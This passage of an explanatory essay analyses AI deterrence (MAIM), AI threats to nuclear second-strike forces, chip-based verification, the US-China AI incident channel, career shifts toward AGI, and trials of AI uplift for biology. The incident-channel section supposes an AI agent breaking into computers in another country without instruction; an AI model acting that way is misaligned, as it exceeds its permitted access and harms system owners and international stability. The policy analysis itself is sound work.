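The units in the table are hypothetical. In the first two rows, the loss of 150 is the prize of 100, which the state no longer wins, plus 50 in wasted spending and wrecked equipment.

| Case | Detection | Success | Loss | Expected loss | Gain | Deterred? |
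|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good intelligence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 150 | about 122 | 100 | Yes |
| Poor intelligence | 0.6 | 0.9 | 150 | 81 | 100 | No |
| Good intelligence, but sabotage only delays the project and costs half the prize | 0.9 | 0.9 | 100 | 81 | 100 | No |
| Good intelligence, but a prize ten times as large | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1,050 | about 851 | 1,000 | No |

The last row is awkward for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument depends on an enormous prize, because that is why rivals would risk an attack to stop a state from winning it. But a larger prize also makes the racing state harder to deter. Suppose successful sabotage would deprive that state of the prize and inflict a further loss of 50. To deter it, the chance that rivals both detect the project and sabotage it successfully must exceed 67% if the prize is worth 100, and 95% if it is worth 1,000. A larger prize may lead rivals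 to spy and attack harder, which would raise the chances of detection and success, but both would have to be close to certain.

### How far the likeness to nuclear deterrence goes

Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The two differ in several ways that affect stability.

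| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites and radars can see a missile launch | Spies or inspectors have to find out what software is running inside a building |
| Attribution | A missile's path usually shows who fired it | Covert sabotage may look like an ordinary fault |
| Red line | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, which companies approach gradually |
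| Time to react | Under 30 minutes for many missiles, though surviving forces can retaliate later | Disputed, from days to years |
| Purpose of the threat | To punish an attack that has already happened | To prevent a project from succeeding |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept much of this in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They call the comparison a teaching aid and say that MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Several objections then lose their force. Wildeford and Delaney, for instance, had doubted that states could reliably retaliate or tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it, and that the saboteur acts before there is anything to retaliate for.

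States have sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear program and sometimes learned to live with it, so the claim that they "will not sit by quietly" is too strong. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel, however, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

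### The critics and the replies

The red line drew the most criticism. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, puts a clear red line first among the things that make nuclear deterrence work. David Abecassis develops the point in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence. He tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing on work by Michael Mazarr, a deterrence scholar at RAND. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, so a state could approach full automation of that research in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

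Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing its own successors would be a clear enough line, and that deterrence can work without an exact one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. But everybody would notice a blackout, whereas AI can take over more and more of a company's research without any visible event. Anthropic's uncertain threshold for automated research suggests that even the developer may find the line hard to place.

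Abecassis also worries that if automated research led to superintelligence within days or weeks, rivals would notice too late that the line had been crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that better monitoring would let states agree on earlier lines. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat. The reply is that espionage comes first and inspections follow. That solves the problem only if the espionage is reliable, and in the example above, deterrence failed when the chance of detection fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

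Another objection concerns what a state loses if its program is sabotaged. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well try. The loss in the condition is then barely larger than the gain, and only near-certain sabotage would deter. Abecassis adds that developers can go back to a version of the model saved before the attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulated crises Abecassis knew of, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it.

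If delaying a rival's project is not enough, a state has to threaten more than the project itself. Deterrence by denial makes an action likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. Abecassis thinks MAIM would drift from denial toward punishment, leading to attacks on targets unrelated to AI and raising the danger of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less risky research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. These are real benefits, but slowing a race is a more modest result than a standoff like the one between nuclear powers.

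Rehman and colleagues also fear that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself, since frightened states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had named it MAIM. This is their best reply, and it supports keeping communication open and data centers away from cities, but it does less to show that announcing threats makes states safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, but publishing a paper cannot make it so.

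*Against racing to AGI* also expects any such standoff to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would let states build dangerous systems with smaller, less visible projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the time to set up inspections, and never meant the standoff to last for decades.

Deterrence scholars have since offered alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also borrow the idea of resilience from the Cold War, when a state that could "ride out" an attack had less reason to fire early. They would make the AI ecosystem harder to disrupt, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want large projects to stay vulnerable. The two sides disagree over whether a data center is more like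 a missile or a city, and both can cite nuclear history because the superpowers protected their weapons while leaving their cities exposed.

### Could AI destroy second-strike capability?

MAIM is motivated by the fear that a state with superintelligence could dominate all others. If its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, that would limit what it could force them to do. How much states have to fear from losing the AI race therefore depends partly on whether AI could remove second-strike capability.

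Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed AI and nuclear deterrence in March 2026 with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. To avoid retaliation, an attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) so that no order to retaliate got through, or shoot down the missiles it fired in response.

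Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for surface wakes. But seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. The defender can also play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. Trucks that carry missiles are easier to spot, and AI is well suited to searching satellite images for them. The defender can respond with netting, dummy vehicles and faster driving, none of which requires advanced AI.

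The attacker's main problem is that it has to find everything. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others:

chance of destroying all ten = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

That leaves a 40% chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. In practice, the submarines' chances of survival would not be independent, because a breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine and a successful trick could hide them all. The attacker could not rehearse the strike on the real targets.

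NC3 is a more plausible target, because AI is already improving cyberattacks. Yet the American system has more than 150 parts, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. A hacker could hardly test an attack on a foreign launch network without risking discovery, and a discovered test might look like the start of a war. Cutting off the leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions on what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

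Missile defense has to track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and tell warheads from decoys, which cost far less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cited a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect system would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that most of these obstacles are matters of cost, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A leading state could then afford large numbers of radar and laser satellites, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More precise weapons could destroy silos with much smaller warheads. He estimates that the death toll of a first strike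 could fall from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo against striking first.

Pimpale's central example compares a missile that costs $1 million with an interceptor that costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, defense would become cheaper than attack, but that is a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile, before counting decoys. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, so the rest of the tenfold reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and production. He expects parts to become much cheaper because their prices include a lot of engineering and testing.

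Nuclear specialists disagree about how soon submarines could become detectable. In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire said he was "profoundly worried" and that the United States could not count on hiding huge submarines even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi thought transparent oceans were not close, but said even a 10% increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its forces. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case if progress is gradual, because a defender needs only to create doubt. They accept that very fast progress could create a dangerous period, especially if a state used AI to reinterpret existing intelligence without rivals noticing.

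Much of the harm could occur without such a breakthrough. Horowitz argues that beliefs about technological progress affect the risks states take. A government that merely fears that its submarines are vulnerable may build more warheads, disperse its launchers or let lower-ranking officers fire the weapons, and each step makes an accident more likely.

### What inspectors would count

Deterrence specialists usually combine threats with arms control, and the best-known arms control proposal for AI is an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need such an agency for superintelligence, with the power to inspect the largest projects. The following month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was open to the idea.

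The IAEA cannot stop a state from building a bomb, but its inspectors can alert other governments in time to respond. As a benchmark, the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a state to make a bomb.

AI chips are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, because few companies can make them and leading models need many of them. Nuclear verification tools would carry over roughly as follows.

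| Tool | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Amounts of material; numbers and locations of missiles | Numbers, types and locations of chips; large training runs |
| Inspection | Visits, seals and cameras | Visits and cameras to confirm that the chips are present; checks on what they are computing |
| Counting rule | New START, which expired in February 2026, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever it carried | A common unit of computing power for different chips; a size above which every data center counts as able to train a leading model |
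| Disposal | Inspectors confirm that a state has destroyed its missiles | Inspectors confirm that old chips no longer work |

A counting rule replaces something hard to see with something inspectors can check. For AI, it would depend on how long a hidden group of chips needs for a dangerous training run. Take the 10²⁶ operations at which Biden's order required reports, and a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 achieves in practice:

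10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A hidden site with 1,000 such chips would need almost eight years, one with 10,000 about 290 days, and one with 100,000 about a month. Inspectors who visited twice a year would have a fair chance of catching the 10,000-chip site. But if better algorithms cut the necessary computation tenfold, that site would finish in about a month. An AI agency would therefore have to keep lowering its limit, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful for making a bomb in twenty years as it is today.

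It is much easier to locate AI chips than to learn what they are doing. Satellites can spot large undeclared data centers, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that report their position. Timing signals between a chip and known landmarks would locate it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. But a declared chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, and companies and governments would not want foreign inspectors reading their code to check.

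Nuclear experts have worked on the similar problem of confirming that an object is a warhead without revealing its design. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the developer had complied. They call this idea speculative, and both states would have to trust the inspecting software.

In his 2023 report *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker concluded that verification for AI could become about as manageable as it had been for nuclear weapons, provided that governments prepared. They would need ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will. In 2025, Baker and several colleagues described six largely independent approaches to checking large AI projects, including security features inside chips,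 separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Much of the technology did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

Some critics of MAIM would also focus on chips. Abecassis would draw the red line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, long before anyone automated research. Rivals could monitor that line far more easily, but it would also hold back useful AI. Pimpale mentions treaties that limit satellites, interceptors or computing power for military research. He doubts that a leading state would sign, because arms control has worked only where both sides bore similar burdens. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would provide the missing incentive. It could persuade a leader who believed the threat, but it is doubtful that rivals could detect a project in time and sabotage it successfully.

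### The American and Chinese dialogue

Actual diplomacy has been more modest. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the talks to Biden and Xi's meeting near San Francisco in 2023. When officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. After the two presidents issued a statement on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest. The administration became more interested in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its skill at breaking into computer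 systems.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where the Chinese government uses "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the channel had no start date and that nobody had specified which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

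In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for using the channel could be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country without anyone's instruction. Each government would first have to make its companies report such incidents, and the two would need to agree on how serious an incident must be to use the channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants both leaders to hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command and control. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows.

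The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It could be very useful if states came to expect sabotage, even though it involves no weapons limits or inspections. If a runaway American agent caused a Chinese data center to fail, China might mistake the failure for a deliberate attack, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. The message would need some supporting evidence, since a real saboteur would also call the damage an accident.

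On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue now existed and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The next day, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the alert channel as a proposal that the two governments were still developing.

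## 2025: the argument over moving careers and grants toward AI

In March 2025, the month Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its staff use this term for a system that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The charity is influential in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that 59% of respondents to a 2024 survey of the movement named it as important for getting them involved. Its decision started an argument that also applies to biosecurity and nuclear experts and to the grants that pay them.

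### The decision and the replies

The charity had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while also advising people on pandemics, nuclear weapons and other subjects. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it said that AGI by 2030 had become plausible and that it could help more people influence laws and norms for AI before they were settled. It would keep its old articles online and still advise on biosecurity where it overlaps with AI, but it would do "little to no investigation" into careers in areas unrelated to AI. It called the shift "taking a bet" and accepted that those areas would become more neglected. It suggested that somebody else might start an organization for biosecurity or nuclear careers that don't involve AI.

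Staff at 80,000 Hours would judge new work by how much it helped AI go better, which left room for some core work. Conor Barnes, who works on the job board, counted biosecurity and nuclear security as relevant. The higher bar for listing jobs would mostly affect global health, animal welfare and climate change. The podcast changed more, from about 12 of 38 main episodes focused on AI in 2024 to a planned share of about 80%.

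On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Rockwell objected that if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs nuclear experts to do their most effective work now, even if they doubt the forecast. Rockwell said it also needs biosecurity experts to build defenses against accidental and deliberate pandemics, whether or not they connect this work with AI. Rockwell wanted the charity to start a separate organization for AI and keep giving broad advice under its old name.

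Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours mostly agreed about the experts. The charity had updated its biological and nuclear articles the year before, and Fenwick thought people in both fields should consider how rapid AI progress might affect their work. But the charity believed it would do the most good by focusing its next efforts on AI, though a separate website remained possible.

This reply is more convincing for established experts than for their successors. Someone who has spent twenty years on arms control can stay in the field without the charity's help, but a student who might have followed the same path will now hear less about it. Another commenter, Jason, was less worried because other organizations can also give career advice. He did not think the decision implied that people already doing useful work elsewhere should switch.

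A later critic said 80,000 Hours was "effectively saying the analysis is done" on how to do the most good. Koehler, who leads its web program, replied that every organization has to choose some intermediate goal. That is true, but a goal based on a forecast needs a rule for when to abandon it. One commenter asked the charity to promise a return to broader advice if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level by 2030. The charity planned to identify warning signs but named no such threshold in its announcement.

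By 2026 the charity had grown to 50 staff and its new career guide had two added chapters on AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026). In June 2026, its website menu still listed engineered pandemics among the core problems. The menu also listed great power conflict, but it had no separate entry for nuclear war. Careers in biosecurity and nuclear security appeared under "other top paths", below eight paths focused on AI. In January, 80,000 Hours (2026) had recorded a long interview on AI and engineered pandemics, including defenses against them.

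Benjamin Todd, the charity's cofounder, told his colleague Qureshi (2026) that pandemic protection mainly needs people who can build companies and do engineering. He thought this work would be good in general, and better still if faster technological progress increased the risk. Much of it is core work, so the charity's advice in 2026 was less one-sided than its announcement had suggested.

### The case for moving

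Most supporters argue first from urgency. Todd said forecasters with good records had put the chance of AI starting to automate AI research in 2026 at about 10%. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, put the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 at 60%. Clark can see more of the research than outsiders, but his company benefits when people believe in its progress. If these estimates are about right, a project that needs ten years to produce results may come too late.

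The period in which people are still writing the rules may also be short. McGuire's early suggestion of a nuclear pledge and Casagrande's briefing before Biden's executive order support this, since one person would find it much harder to have such an effect in a mature field. But early influence does not always last, as Trump's revocation of the order shows.

Supporters also point to the shortage of people. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI. Todd gave the example of METR, which had about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. Few of the people who could fill such gaps have handled dangerous viruses or worked on nuclear command, and companies cannot quickly train them in those areas.

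Finally, AI may multiply biological and nuclear risks. If so, a virologist who tests AI models is still working on pandemics, in an area where the danger is growing. But higher risk also strengthens the case for core biosecurity and nuclear work. If AI tripled the chance of an attack, a detection system that halves the deaths from any attack would save three times as many lives on average.

### The case against

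In *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* (2025), the research group Rethink Priorities replied at length to the idea that AI makes other work pointless. One of its concerns is that a field that pauses until the effects of AI are clear will lose expertise and resources, and may have nobody left to help when help is needed. Nuclear policy had already suffered some of these losses after MacArthur's exit.

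Rethink Priorities also argues that core work can help the world through an AI crisis. Systems for monitoring pathogens and cooperating across borders would be valuable if governments had to respond together to a dangerous AI. AI also makes some core projects more useful. Making it harder to buy the ingredients for a biological weapon helps only somewhat while attackers lack the knowledge to make one, but it helps more once AI supplies that knowledge and the ingredients become the main obstacle.

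In the comments, a critic pointed out that this answers only half of the argument. AI could undercut core work by making it useless, or outweigh it by offering something better to do, even if core work kept all its value. Rethink Priorities had deliberately left that second comparison aside, but its article cites figures that illustrate it. The philosopher Toby Ord once estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons. On these numbers, cutting the nuclear risk by 1% does as much good as cutting the AI risk by 0.01%, so a nuclear expert should stay if her proportional effect on the nuclear risk would be more than a hundred times as large. This is possible in a small field with few experts. Ord's figures also leave out most of the harm from a nuclear war that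 kills hundreds of millions of people but from which humanity recovers.

Anyone who moves into AI because of a forecast risks relying on one that turns out to be wrong. Rethink Priorities recalls that in 1951 Bertrand Russell expected one of three outcomes by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable: the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government. 80,000 Hours cited a question on the forecasting site Metaculus whose estimate for AGI moved from the late 2050s in March 2022 to 2030 three years later. That estimate could move again. David Mathers, a commenter, objected that a system could meet the question's criteria without being able to replace a human worker. Niel Bowerman, the charity's chief executive, agreed that it was a mediocre measure and said he had included it to show how far expectations had shifted.

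Crowding is harder to assess. In a survey of 91 organizations, 80,000 Hours found that its job board was sending more low-quality candidates than in 2024, although the organizations were as satisfied with it as before. This suggests that such jobs attract many applicants, but not that enough of them are virologists. The charity's reasoning also gives some support to staying in biosecurity. In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, it notes that climate change gets over ten times as much investment as efforts to prevent engineered pandemics, which it considers potentially more destructive than climate change.

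The psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised a different objection in the forum discussion. He thinks safety-minded people who joined AI companies failed to slow them down and made them look more responsible than they were. If he is right, some of the new jobs do harm. Koehler answered that the charity's staff are less pessimistic about AI, and that studying how a pause could work would fall within their new focus.

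The main objections in that discussion did not come from people writing as biosecurity or nuclear specialists, but specialists have given their reasons elsewhere. The nuclear experts Vaddi described thought they had more pressing problems than AI. Batalis, who did take up AI, worried about existing gaps in biosecurity, and neither argument depends on when AGI arrives.

### A simple model of net gain

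An invented example helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose an expert doing core work considers a job on AI, and measure the good done in arbitrary units per year:

net gain per year = transferable skill × marginal value at the new task − marginal value at the old task − switching cost / years remaining

The marginal value is what one more skilled person adds, given everyone already doing the task. Transferable skill is the share of this value that the expert can deliver in the new job. The switching cost includes retraining and lost contacts, spread over the years in which the new work can still make a difference. With illustrative inputs of 0.8, 16, 10, 6 and 3:

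0.8 × 16 − 10 − 6/3 = +0.8

The move is just worthwhile. If others take similar jobs first and crowding lowers the value of the new task from 16 to 14, it no longer is:

0.8 × 14 − 10 − 6/3 = −0.8

The table shows how far each input can change, with the others fixed, before the gain disappears.

| Input | Example | Gain is zero at | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable skill | 0.8 | 0.75 | How much expertise about pathogens or arsenals applies to AI |
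| Value at the new task | 16 | 15 | The size of the AI risk, crowding, and whether the job helps at all |
| Value at the old task | 10 | 10.8 | Whether AI makes core work less useful or more |
| Switching cost | 6 | 8.4 | How much depth the expert loses, and how hard it is to return |
| Years remaining | 3 | 2.1 | When advanced AI will arrive |

A change of 6 to 8% in any of the first three inputs reverses the answer, and nobody can estimate them that precisely, so close cases will stay disputed. The model is more useful for finding clear cases, such as that of an expert nobody could replace.

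It also shows that a short deadline is not in itself a reason to move. With two years remaining instead of three, the gain falls from +0.8 to −0.2, because the expert has less time to recover the switching cost. A shorter deadline favors moving only if it raises the value of the new task or lowers the value of the old one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, questions whether it raises the value of the new task. The note separates the probability of early AGI from how much good a person could do if it came early, and disputes the common assumption that a person could clearly do more good in that case than if AGI came later.

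The formula treats the date of AGI as known, but it is uncertain. Suppose moving gains 4 units a year for three years if AGI comes soon, and loses 1 unit a year for twenty years if it doesn't. The total is a gain of 12 or a loss of 20, so the move is justified only if the chance of an early AGI is above about 63%. Being able to go back can matter as much as having a good forecast. If the expert could notice the mistake and return after five years with no further loss, the threshold would fall to about 29%.

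### Newcomers, experts and organizations

Newcomers have little expertise to give up. Someone who would be half as useful as an expert in either field, and who has a switching cost of only 1, would gain 0.5 × 16 − 5 − 1/3, or about 2.7 units a year, by choosing AI. Todd thinks people can get into many AI roles within a few months, whereas training a virologist takes years. But the calculation covers only one person, and if most newcomers follow it, core fields will have few experts in fifteen years. Nuclear policy was already losing its newest members first.

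Mid-career experts' situations vary more. Todd described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone needs to plan for the earliest. A senior official can use their authority immediately, while a graduate may have more influence later. An official whose job already involves AI could waste that advantage by leaving.

Experts can also divide their time. If the expert in the example spent one day a week on AI without retraining, the gain would be 0.2 × (0.8 × 16 − 10), or 0.56 units, which is 70% of the gain from a complete move, and the expert would keep the old job. This estimate assumes that a part-time adviser is as effective per day as a full-time one, which is plausible for reviewing test questions but not for running a research program. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (2025) takes a similar middle position, arguing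 that people in every field should plan for AI but need not all work on AI safety.

Each analyst who switches changes the value of moving the next one. Suppose the first switch lowers the value of the new task to 15 and raises that of the remaining core work to 11, because fewer people are left to do it. Switching would then lose the second analyst 1 unit a year. A policy group with ten analysts might do best to move one or two and keep the rest.

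80,000 Hours had reasons to go further, since its staff found it hard to convey urgency about AI while giving many causes equal space. But its decision affects the choices of thousands of readers, so crowding in AI and gaps elsewhere become more likely. Jason's test for such an organization was whether others could sooner fill a gap in AI advice or one in general advice. That seems a better test than the importance of AI alone.

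Grants are easier to move than people because money needs no retraining. Using the same values, and assuming a grant buys equally skilled work in either field, a funder would calculate a gain of 6 units (16 − 10), while the expert would calculate 0.8. The difference comes from lost skill and switching costs, which the people who depend on the grant bear. A funder who overlooks these losses will move too much money too quickly.

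A commenter on Rethink Priorities' article claimed, without giving figures, that funding for catastrophic risks other than AI had fallen dramatically. The commenter proposed increasing grants for AI while holding nuclear and pandemic funding steady, because AI could make both dangers worse. Rethink Priorities replied that a funder couldn't do this if it put AI, pandemics and nuclear war into one fixed budget for catastrophic risks, since every additional dollar for AI would have to come from the other two.

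## 2025 and 2026: what trials show about AI and biological weapons

The case for moving a biosecurity expert from core work to AI depends partly on how much AI adds to the danger from biological weapons. At the end of 2024, the evidence consisted mainly of expert questioning and two studies of written attack plans. Since then, biosecurity groups have written much harder tests for the models, and one group has run an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 beginners.

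### Tests of practical knowledge

Researchers from the Center for AI Safety, two universities and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, created the Virology Capabilities Test of April 2025, a test on experiments that have gone wrong. In TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio describes a typical question, in which a scientist explains which virus is growing in which cells and what has gone wrong, and asks for the most likely cause. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

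The test's format helps explain the experts' low score. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. But the models faced the same format. By 2026 the latest ones scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of leading virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

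The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score doesn't mean that a model can guide an attack. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, treats the model's result as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

### The precautions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs for its user, as "High" in biology. OpenAI uses this label for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm with a known biological threat. Both companies said they could no longer rule out that their models had this ability, though neither claimed to have shown that they did.

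Tests like SecureBio's made up much of the evidence. The research group Epoch AI found that automatically graded questions accounted for about 40% of the biological evaluations that Anthropic reported, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had also run its own trials, in which novices tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues write that the trials showed notable uplift and contributed to the level 3 decision, but that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

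With so few people, a company could rule out very little. The two decisions are therefore better evidence of the state of testing than of the danger. They were still reasonable, because a company can relax a safeguard later if it proves unnecessary.

SecureBio and its partners had sent their results to the main developers months before publication. TIME reports that Elon Musk's xAI responded by publishing a plan that promised virology safeguards for future models. A test written by biosecurity specialists was changing company policy before anyone had large-scale laboratory evidence.

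### 153 beginners in a laboratory

That evidence came from Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 once it came out in August. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous biology, were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

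Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they resemble building a virus from its published genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

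Hong and colleagues' preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three middle tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five with only the internet (6.6%), although almost everyone involved had expected a different result.

| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
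| Forecast by biology experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated both the models and what beginners can do in eight weeks. The second error weakened the trial, because with only nine successes a difference of one person is not meaningful. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of success.

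Other measures favor the model group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the model group. The models seem to have helped people start and continue tasks more than finish them.

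More than half of the beginners managed to grow cells with only the internet, although the task was expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had emphasized. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that people can learn some of this skill by watching others. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

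### What the interval allows

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. It expresses the effect as a ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with AI models / success rate with the internet only

The estimated ratio for a typical task of this kind is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range. If 10% of beginners would complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate with AI models is about 14%, with a plausible range of 7% to 26%.

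So the results are consistent with AI models that slightly hinder beginners, make no difference, or more than double their success rate. Hong and colleagues put the chance of at least some benefit at 85.5%. They also found that a fivefold or tenfold gain, which some warnings about AI and biology assumed, is very unlikely. Citing the trial as proof that AI gives no uplift reads too much into it, as does quoting "1.4 times" without the interval.

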